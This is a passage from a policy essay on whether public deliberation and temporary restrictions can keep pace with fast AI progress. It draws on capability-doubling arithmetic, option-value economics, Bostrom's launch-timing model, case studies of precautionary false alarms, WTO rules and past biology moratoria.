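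The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. In November 2026 METR used it to assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main result was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

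The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder networks, and on 1 December it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest one in every completed run. This network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), which adds that the pace of progress had caught the institute off guard. This was rapid progress for eight months, although in the December test the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders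 were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

### The growth formula

If a capability doubles every *d* months, it goes through *D*/*d* doublings while a decision is being made. It therefore grows by a factor of

2^(D/d)

where *D* and *d* are in the same units. With METR's recent doubling time of about four months, a four-month assembly gives 2^(4/4), or 2. A three-year law gives 2^(36/4), which is 2⁹, or 512. The table adds two of the OECD's averages and shows what happens with the slower doubling time of 6.5 months from METR's whole record.

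| Process | Duration | Growth if *d* = 4 months | Growth if *d* = 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens' jury | 5 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Four-month assembly | 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Average citizens' assembly | 47 weeks | 6.5 times | 3.2 times |
| Three-year law | 36 months | 512 times | 46 times |

Suppose that when a four-month assembly first meets, the best model can complete half of the tasks that take a person ten hours, and that this task length doubles every four months. By the last meeting it is 20 hours. The evidence members heard at the start is out of date, but an expert could update them in an afternoon. After three years the task length would be 5,120 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Nobody has measured anything like that, and the calculation assumes that all nine doublings arrive on schedule.

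A small change in the doubling time, *d*, makes a large difference over three years. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. If the doubling time is four months, a 10 percent change either way would put the growth in the time horizon over three years between about 290-fold and 1,024-fold.

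A factor of 512 also doesn't mean that AI becomes 512 times as capable in any general sense. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of the time people needed. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

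A law does not necessarily fall behind by the full growth over *D*, because legislators can change the text while they debate it. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and legislators added such rules before reaching a political agreement in December 2023. Those rules applied 20 months after the agreement. With a four-month doubling time, that is five doublings, or a factor of 32. This is still a lot of change, but the first two and a half years of debate did not add to it.

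The formula says nothing about whether a decision comes too late. That depends on *W*, the decision window. If one knew that a question would be settled once the time horizon reached *k* times its present length, one could turn the formula round:

W = d × log₂ k

If *d* is four months and *k* is 8, the window is three doublings, or 12 months. An error in *k* changes the window only modestly, since doubling the danger level adds just four months. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the window by less than five months.

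Naam (2026) suggests a larger correction in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work at OpenAI and Google, using the 80 percent horizon, which is the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time. For the same models, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would add some 20 months to the window if the danger depends on messy real work rather than tidy test problems. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than the extrapolations predict, so the true addition could be longer. However, some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make agents look worse than they are.

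### Limits of the comparison

All these calculations depend on *k*, which nobody knows. No particular task length marks when a model becomes dangerous. The security institute's tests come closer to identifying that point, but an attack on a real company also depends on who can use the model, whether its safeguards hold and whether anyone is watching the network. Progress on such tests can also be abrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the hardest network and its successors always did, so a smooth doubling curve would have given little warning.

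People who have read the same evidence also disagree about how much time there is for deliberation. Cotra (2026), responding to METR's assessment of Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought. However, he considers a runaway acceleration after that far from inevitable, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most questions about AI will stay open for decades. The OECD's scenarios for 2030 range from a plateau to faster progress, and *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* reports that the OECD could not rule any of them out.

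A citizens' jury could finish its work within any of these windows if somebody commissioned it promptly. Ireland's 25 months would be too long under Cotra's extrapolation but short enough under Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The 79 months for the AI Act's high-risk rules would fit only the slower forecasts. The disagreement about *W* therefore matters much more for legislation than for discussion.

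Some decisions are made too quickly even for a citizens' jury. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon required the newest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. A jury takes five weeks on average from its first meeting to its last. To influence decisions like this, citizens have to discuss the general rule rather than each new model.

Many of the disputes that put AI in the ambiguous class are about general rules. One is whether a company may expose people to a risk of catastrophe without their consent, and who could consent on their behalf. Another is how much danger a society should accept for a medical advance, or for cheaper software. A model released next month is unlikely to make a careful answer to these questions obsolete. In Ireland, the assembly's members needed accurate medical and legal information, but they had to work through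 a conflict between the rights of a woman and those of a foetus, which no new medical device would have settled.

New capabilities can still affect such answers. People need some idea of what the technology can do, because they might accept a one-in-a-thousand risk for a cancer cure but refuse it for a better chatbot. They may also change their minds once a danger that seemed remote is close. But they don't need the latest test scores to say what kind of benefit could justify a risk, or whose agreement a company should have to seek.

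Technical findings age much faster. A panel that studied AI and computer security in April 2026 would have heard that the best model could break into a small, poorly defended network. By December, its evidence on capabilities would have been badly out of date. If the panel had recommended a list of approved models, officials would have had to start again. But if it had recommended that no company release a model able to break into well-defended networks until outsiders had tested the safeguards, officials could have applied that rule to GPT-6.2 Astra without another meeting.

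## When waiting to decide is worth its cost

Holding a citizens' jury can be a mistake even if it finishes within the decision window, because people may lose more during the five-week wait than the discussion is worth to them. They might, for instance, go without a useful product or a medicine. Whether to wait depends largely on whether the step can be undone and whether anyone will know more by the end.

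### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices such as whether to develop land that nobody could later restore. The usual test approves such a project if its *expected value*, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is positive. The three economists showed that this test is too lenient when a step is irreversible and the people deciding expect to learn more. Going ahead now gives up the chance to act on later knowledge, and the value of that chance is called the *option value*.

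In a hypothetical example, a technology yields benefits of 20 in each of two periods but has a 10 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 300. Society can adopt it now, or wait one period and find out whether it is dangerous.

- **Adopt now:** 20 + 20 − (0.1 × 300) = 10.
- **Wait and learn:** 0.9 × 20 = 18. There is a 90 percent chance that the technology proves safe and yields one period of benefits. Otherwise society rejects it and loses nothing.

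Waiting has an expected value 8 higher than adopting now, even though adopting now passes the usual test. There is a 90 percent chance that the technology is safe, in which case waiting loses 20, for an expected loss of 18. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case waiting avoids a loss of 300 but gives up benefits of 40. That is a net gain of 260, for an expected gain of 26.

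With these benefits and losses, adopting now has a positive expected value if the chance of the loss is below about 13 percent, but waiting is still better whenever that chance is above about 7 percent. So someone who puts the chance at 8 percent and someone who puts it at 80 percent should both prefer to wait.

So far we have assumed that waiting reveals the truth. Suppose deliberation settles the matter only with probability *q*. If it fails, society knows no more in the second period than it did in the first. Adopting the technology then would be worth 20 − 30 = −10, so society does without it and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth 18*q*, which is more than 10 only if *q* is greater than about 0.56. A discussion with an even chance of settling the question would not be worth the delay.

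This is a fairly demanding standard for an ambiguous risk, since Renn and Schweizer rarely saw true consensus. But "settling" the matter here only means reaching a judgment that someone will act on, and a vote after a good discussion can produce one. People may also learn about their own values. The 10 percent could be the chance that, after hearing one another's reasons, they would see some effect of the technology as a grave loss rather than something they can live with.

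The two-period example favors waiting because the technology has so little time to produce benefits. Over ten periods, adopting now would be worth 200 − 30 = 170, and waiting one period to learn the truth would be worth 0.9 × 180 = 162. Adopting now is better here because the benefits continue even after the loss, and ten periods of them make up for much of it. Human extinction would be different, since it would end the benefits too. If the loss struck at once and wiped out all the benefits, adopting now would be worth (0.9 × 200) − 30 = 150, and waiting would again be better at 162.

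According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), firms deciding whether to adopt AI can pay for a limited trial instead of committing now or waiting. A trial lets them learn how the technology works in their own organisation before they make the expensive commitment. Waiting costs less but doesn't teach them this.

A rival who does not wait can change whether waiting is worthwhile. If the rival adopts the technology and any disaster would hit everyone, waiting gives up the benefits without preventing the loss, unless the discussion also changes what the rival does. If the loss would fall only on those who adopt, waiting becomes more attractive, because those who wait can learn from the rival's experience without risking the loss themselves. But the rival may also take the market, leaving little to gain in the second period. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint in AI development,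 a leader that pauses alone is overtaken after about 12 months, although this figure depends largely on how quickly the follower is assumed to catch up.

### Why a more powerful technology might spread more slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector in their model can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may bring a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses, but nobody knows this at the start. Much depends on four assumptions:

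- The damage from a disaster is proportional to how capable the technology has become.
- Some sectors that are using the technology when disaster strikes can't switch back.
- If a disaster is coming, it is equally likely to arrive in any given year, so each quiet year is mildly good news.
- This good news comes at the same rate however many sectors use the technology.

A sector should then adopt once its gain from the technology this year is greater than

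(chance that disaster strikes this year) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (lifetime cost of being unable to switch back)

The first of these terms shrinks as years pass without incident. The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt AI first, and the others should follow, slowly at first and then faster.

If a disaster causes a yearly loss that starts at *L* and grows at rate *g*, and people discount the future at rate *ρ*, the present value of the losses is *L*/(*ρ* − *g*). Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4 percent. If the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, the damage grows at the same rate, and its present value is about 71 times the first year's loss. At 3.8 percent, it is 500 times that loss. Faster improvement also makes success more valuable, but a few years' delay takes away only a small part of that value, while an irreversible disaster would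 do enormous harm. So if a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, at least after an initial period.

Their numerical illustration assumes a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, with an average wait of 20 years. If it came, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times each sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. After 40 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come would have fallen to about 3 percent.

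The direction of this result is more believable than the number of years. The higher growth rate is just below the discount rate, where the cost formula is extremely sensitive. Once growth reaches 4 percent, the total benefits become infinite and the model breaks down, so it can't describe the century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible. The result also reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, so faster improvement there justifies faster, though still gradual, adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption might be best if regulation could prevent misuse.

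Without regulation, companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For instance, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation even if it were disastrous for democracy. One remedy in the paper is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, and let everyone else use it freely. A society could then deliberate about AI in power stations, for example, without delaying its use in translation.

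### Harms that appear only in use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, rejects the fourth assumption, that knowledge arrives with time whether or not anyone uses the technology. He calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harm only by using AI, and discover it sooner the more they use it. Economic Policy's summary of his work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as effects that are hard to assess without real deployment.

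Suppose, in his model, that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 30 percent chance of also doing damage of 5 per period. Using it for one period has an expected value of 1 − (0.3 × 5) = −0.5, so it would not be worth using for that period alone. But if full use reveals whether the damage is real, and people can then stop, there is a 70 percent chance of a safe benefit of 1 in the next period. Ignoring any discount for time, the total is −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2, so the expected loss in the first period is worth accepting in order to learn.

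If people can't stop once they start, a partial step may be best. If the chance of damage is lowered to 20 percent, a period of use breaks even on average. Full adoption is then worth nothing over the two periods, and so is staying out, because nobody learns anything. Adopting halfway is worth 0.2, because it gives an even chance of detecting the damage, if there is any, while locking in only half of the possible use.

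The table shows how each kind of learning changes how much AI a society should adopt at first, compared with a world where no learning is possible. An optimist here expects the benefits to outweigh the harm, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less; pessimists may adopt more |
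| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt less; no change for pessimists |

Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that an optimist should be cautious about irreversible steps. They disagree mostly about reversible steps and about what a pessimist should do.

Each view of learning fits some of the harms of AI. As Narayanan and Kapoor noted, the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers. Longer discussion beforehand would probably not have revealed it. But the UK's AI Security Institute learned from tests on simulated networks, without waiting for a real attack, that new models could break into company networks with no active defenders. Learning by doing would not help with extinction, and Gans is writing mainly about harms with precedents, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to computer security.

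If a harm shows up only in use, participants in a public discussion will know little more after six months of waiting than on the first day, and *q* will be low. They would do better to discuss a limited trial and meet again when the results are in. A government can also prepare remedies, such as support for people who lose their jobs. In Gans's model, better remedies reduce the value of learning by doing, because mistakes do less harm.

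### Deaths during the delay

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) counts these deaths as a harm of delay because superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation, when both having it and refusing it are dangerous.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it succeeds, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. When the chance of failure is *x*, launching raises average life expectancy if

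(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the 1,400 would become 60 and the limit would fall to 33 percent.

Few people propose never launching at all, so the choice that matters more is how long to wait for safety research. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die of other causes. Rearranging his formula gives the level of risk at which to stop waiting:

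(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate today (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives a risk of 19 percent. At that level, another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk, roughly the share of people who would miss out by dying during that year. The table shows the results for several rates of progress.

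| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In Bostrom's table, long waits make sense only when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If research achieves little, people die during a wait that doesn't make AI much safer, and if it moves very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom also argues that safety work would probably progress fastest once researchers had the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

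By a rough estimate from the same figures, delaying a successful launch for a five-week citizens' jury would lead to about 6 million more deaths, or 0.07 percent of the world's population. The jury would save more lives than the delay lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point. A process as long as Ireland's 25 months would lead to about 130 million more deaths, and would have to lower the chance by about 1.6 points to make up for them. These deaths occur only if the launch has to wait for the discussion, so a jury that meets while engineers are still building the system would add none.

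Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, and leaves future generations for later work. Anyone who thinks future lives matter too will regard extinction as a far greater loss than 8 billion deaths, and will accept a longer wait to avoid it. Bostrom also points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. An average life expectancy can't determine how much danger a healthy child should face to give a dying grandparent a chance of a cure. This is a conflict of values, and a good reason to hold the kind of discussion Renn recommends.

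Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also warns that a badly run pause could do harm, for example by coming so early that people find it pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

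### Late warnings and false alarms

With earlier risks, governments have sometimes waited too long and sometimes acted when they didn't need to. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two large collections of such cases. The first, from 2001, had 14 case studies covering 1896 to 2000, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. In all of them, people warned of a danger early and nobody acted to prevent it. British factory inspectors, for instance, reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999.

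The editors of the first volume also invited industry to submit cases of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 alleged false alarms. They counted an alleged false alarm as real only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more), that the risk didn't exist.

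| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unclear | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were swine flu, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, and that fear of a false alarm is no reason to avoid precaution.

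Their evidence supports the weaker conclusion that many famous examples of over-regulation are bad examples. It can't show how often precaution goes wrong, because the 88 cases are ones that somebody chose to complain about, mostly supplied by a few authors, and not a representative sample of regulations. The European Environment Agency's 14 cases aren't representative either, because its editors picked known failures. Comparing 14 with 4 therefore doesn't show which mistake is more common.

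The definition of a false alarm is also strict. If all 32 unclear cases turned out to be harmless activities that regulators had restricted, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36. The eleven cases without regulation can also involve real harm, as when British parents stopped vaccinating their children. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they publish the full list so that others can do so.

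Gans's point about learning implies a further bias, because needless bans are harder to detect than missed dangers. If regulators allow a dangerous product, the harm it does eventually provides evidence of the mistake, but if they ban a safe one, nobody uses it and evidence of its safety may never appear. Hansen and Tickner suggest that over-regulation "can be quickly caught", but by their own account the American authorities approved no new uses of food irradiation from the late 1960s until the 1980s.

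The swine flu case is the closest of the four to a decision under time pressure. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Government experts feared that the virus would return the next winter. One member of the committee that advised on vaccines suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed the idea. Members who wanted to act immediately believed that distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. They had some reason to think so, because when a pandemic arrived in 1957, only about a quarter of the doses had been given.

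President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time officials suspended the programme in December, after reports of a rare nerve disease that was more common among the vaccinated. The pandemic never came. In March 1976, officials had reasonably judged that *D*, the time needed to get the vaccine to everyone, was longer than *W*. But vaccination is irreversible too, so option value was a reason against vaccinating as well as for it. There was also time to consider new evidence, since British and American studies had suggested before the programme ended that the virus was mild.

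Early warnings are of little use to a government that won't act on them. According to the preface to the 2001 volume, quoted in the European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, the absence of "political will" was an even more important factor in the volume's cases than the lack of trusted information. In the two-period example, waiting was worth 18 only because society would reject the technology if it learned of the danger. If a government would adopt it anyway, waiting one period is worth 20 − 30 = −10, whatever the discussion reveals.

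## Temporary restrictions while a dispute continues

In the two-period example, waiting was valuable because nobody used the technology while society learned about it. In practice, companies will often go ahead unless somebody stops them. *Provisional precaution* is a temporary restriction that people adopt while they are unsure of the risk, together with a duty to gather evidence and a date or condition for review. It can keep a decision window open while the dispute continues. Neither side has to change its mind about the risk, but those who think the activity is safe have to accept a delay, and those who think it is dangerous have to accept that the restriction may end.

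The table shows the parts of such a restriction, using an invented rule about open-weight models, which developers can't recall after releasing them.

| Part | What it settles | In the invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | How much evidence of danger justifies acting | A model breaks into a well-defended network in an independent test |
| Scope | What people must stop doing, and what they may continue | Nobody may publish the model's parameters, but the developer may sell access through its own servers |
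| Research duty | What somebody has to find out | A public institute tests whether the model's safeguards survive tampering |
| Burden of proof | Who has to supply the evidence | The developer, if it wants to publish sooner |
| Review date | When somebody must decide again | After 12 months |
| Lifting or extending | What happens on that date | The ban lapses unless the legislature votes to renew it |

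The choice in the last row determines who gains by stalling. If the ban lapses automatically, its opponents only have to prolong the discussion until the model is public and the decision no longer matters. If the ban continues automatically, its supporters benefit from delay, and it can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Requiring a vote for each renewal at least makes somebody answerable for the extra time.

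A temporary ban also has to meet the timing condition. In the earlier invented example, a permanent law takes effect in month 36, but the window may close in month 24. The ban solves this problem if it starts by month 24 and lasts until month 36. If officials impose it in month 12, it has to last two years. A one-year ban would expire in month 24, and the systems could spread for a year before the law took effect.

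Adopting the temporary ban also takes time. In that example, parliament needed 14 months and the regulator 8. If they started today, without waiting for the citizens' assembly, the ban would take effect in month 22, two months before the window closes. If the window closed in month 18 instead, only officials who already had the power to act could keep the question open.

### The model in trade law

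The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a binding form of provisional precaution. Its agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures covers rules against food hazards, pests and diseases, and normally requires governments to have sufficient scientific evidence for them. Article 5.7 makes an exception. In *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, identified four requirements for using it:

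1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases its measure on the information available.
3. The government seeks the further information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

A government has to meet all four conditions. The first two apply to adopting a measure and the other two to keeping it, so a restriction that was lawful at first can become unlawful if the government then does nothing.

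Japan failed the third and fourth requirements. It banned imports of fruit and nuts that might carry the codling moth, an orchard pest. Exporters who wanted an exemption had to prove that their treatment killed the moth, and the United States objected to having to repeat the tests for every variety of each fruit. The Appellate Body accepted that Article 5.7 doesn't prescribe what information a government must collect or what results it must get, but held that the information must bear on the reason for the measure. Japan had not examined whether the treatment worked differently on different varieties. It had also taken too long over its review. Japan had been under the duty to review for only about four years, but the missing evidence would have been fairly easy to collect.

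The American position wasn't well founded either. One of the experts advising on the case said there was so far no scientific basis for assuming that one treatment would work on all varieties, including future ones, and thought it unfortunate that nobody had run a research programme on the question. Neither government had used the years provided by Japan's restriction to settle this modest factual dispute.

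The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is broader, covering the environment as well as health and allowing responses as mild as funding research or informing the public. Officials must first identify a possible harm and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. Any measure should be proportionate, which rules out aiming at zero risk, and officials should compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting. They may require a producer to supply the missing evidence, as the law already does for medicines, pesticides and food additives, but the Commission rejects this as a general rule.

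The Commission would keep a measure for as long as the evidence is inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society, without insisting on a fixed end date. It adds that tight budgets and political priorities are no excuse for slow research. This open-ended approach is reasonable for an uncertain risk, but it could make a restriction on an ambiguous risk permanent, because science may never resolve people's disagreement about it.

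A government can use Article 5.7 only when the evidence is too thin to assess the risk, not when people have the same evidence but disagree about what to do. Even then, its use is awkward to defend because, as Vecchione points out in *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?*, WTO procedure makes the defending country prove that sufficient evidence does not exist.

Neither text was written for AI, and trade law would not normally govern a decision about releasing a model. Adapting them to an ambiguous risk would mean widening the trigger and adding a duty to deliberate. The government would impose the restriction because informed people disagree about a serious, irreversible step, and it would then have to organise a discussion, as well as research, before the review date.

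### Three moratoria compared

Scientists or governments have halted disputed work in biology several times. Three of these cases ended very differently.

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Genetically modified crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms | US federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious | New approvals in the European Union |
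| How long | From July 1974; most work could resume after February 1975, and official US guidelines followed in June 1976 | October 2014 to December 2017 | June 1999 to at least August 2003 |
| What people learned | How to match laboratory precautions to the estimated danger | Only a small share of the experiments seemed to need extra oversight | More about effects on farmland, but not which effects should count as harm |
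| How it ended | Research under graded safety rules | Review of the riskiest proposals before funding | Stricter laws, a few approvals and continued deadlock |

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and several colleagues published a letter asking researchers to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments, such as putting genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that did not already have them. The moratorium was to last until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that all of them complied.

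About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*, they were mostly scientists, with some representatives of companies and government agencies. They agreed that most research could resume if the precautions matched the danger. The safest experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them from the late 1970s as the feared accidents did not happen.

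The scientists finished quickly in part because they left the most divisive questions off the agenda. They discussed laboratory safety but not whether people should alter genes at all. In IRGC's terms, they treated the problem as an uncertain risk and ignored much of what made it ambiguous.

The wider argument came afterwards. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments and asked a panel of lay residents to study them. After hearing from experts, the panel recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additional safeguards. The council adopted similar rules in February, about seven months after the ban began. Of the cases here, this is the best example of a restriction giving the public time to deliberate, though it concerned one city, and the universities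 had a strong incentive to help the panel finish.

The gain-of-function pause followed accidents at US government laboratories, including possible exposures to anthrax. It had no set end date and was to last until a broad deliberative process produced a new policy. Consultants assessed the risks and benefits, the National Academies held public meetings, and an advisory board reported in May 2016. Funding resumed 19 months later, under a procedure in which a committee first reviews proposals that could create a dangerous pandemic virus.

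That decision settled only who would review the experiments. People still disagreed about how much risk to the public the possible findings justified. The pause had never covered research funded privately or by other governments. The Covid-19 pandemic revived the argument, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension while officials wrote a stricter policy.

### How the European halt became paralysis

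In June 1999 a group of European governments, including those of France and Italy, announced they would accept no new genetically modified (GM) crops until the EU revised its rules. They wanted tougher risk assessment, labels, and a way to trace GM products through the supply chain, according to *The interplay between societal concerns and the regulatory frame on GM crops* (Devos, Reheul and colleagues, 2006). The EU largely met these demands. From October 2002, a new directive made regulators consider indirect and long-term effects, monitor crops after approval and consult the public. Laws passed in 2003 dealt with labelling and tracing.

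Even after laws became stricter, European and national experts still disagreed about which harms to count and what to compare them with. A GM crop might look acceptable compared with conventional farming, which already harms wildlife, but unacceptable compared with organic farming. Devos and colleagues cite large field trials showing that switching between maize and oilseed rape could affect wild plants and animals more than switching to a GM version of the same crop. These results were useful, but they did not determine which kind of farming should be the standard. IRGC uses GM crops as an example of an ambiguous risk.

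Opportunities to learn also shrank as field trials fell by 76 percent between 1998 and 2001 and companies moved research abroad. The halt was only one cause, since activists were also destroying trial plots and shoppers were rejecting GM food. But if a restriction requires research and also drives researchers away, that research becomes harder to do.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003. Three years later, a panel ruled that the halt had caused "undue delay" in approvals. It found such delay for 24 of the 27 products in dispute, according to the US Trade Representative's record of the case, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel did not rule on whether GM crops were safe.

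The length of a delay mattered less to the panel than the reason for it. *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (Oliva and Zarrilli, 2007) mentions a GM potato application that had been pending for more than seven years, and the panel was not satisfied that this delay was undue. But the panel rejected two possible justifications for the general halt. If the EU found its existing law too weak, it could have approved crops with extra conditions. If the science was still developing, regulators could still decide based on what they knew. The panel reasoned that without some limit, precaution would "swallow the discipline" of having to finish.

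The EU had never formally adopted the halt as a policy, as InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006) notes, and it denied before the panel that any moratorium existed. This made the halt hard to review, because no text specified what evidence would end it and no official had a duty to reconsider it. Some EU countries also banned crops that the EU had already approved, and tried to defend these bans under Article 5.7. They lost because the EU's scientific committees had already found enough evidence to assess the crops, according to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*.

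Opinion surveys give some support to the view that this was not paralysis but a decision by Europeans against GM crops. But a government that has made such a decision can state and defend it. Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, note that the panel left room for restrictions with aims other than safety, which may be lawful without scientific proof if they comply with other trade agreements. An open ban on ethical grounds might have lost in court, but it would have given applicants an answer.

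Approvals resumed in 2004, but the deadlock continued. *EU Adventures of Herculex* (Weimer and Pisani) describes an application to grow an insect-resistant maize. The EU's food safety agency issued six opinions on it, and a court finally ruled against the Commission for its delay. In 2015 the EU let each country ban cultivation for reasons that could include farming policy and land use, and more than half of them did so in at least part of their territory. This arrangement resembles a "consensus about dissent", and nothing about the crops had prevented the EU from adopting it fifteen years earlier.

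The outcomes differed mainly because of who could end each restriction and what they had to agree on. The scientists behind the 1974 letter wanted to get back to work and only had to agree on precautions. The European governments that opposed approvals lost little by prolonging the halt, because their voters disliked GM food. They would also have had to agree on what kind of farming Europe should have, and more time and more science were not enough to settle that. Nobody had to hold a vote on whether to continue the halt.

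### The objection that precaution forbids everything

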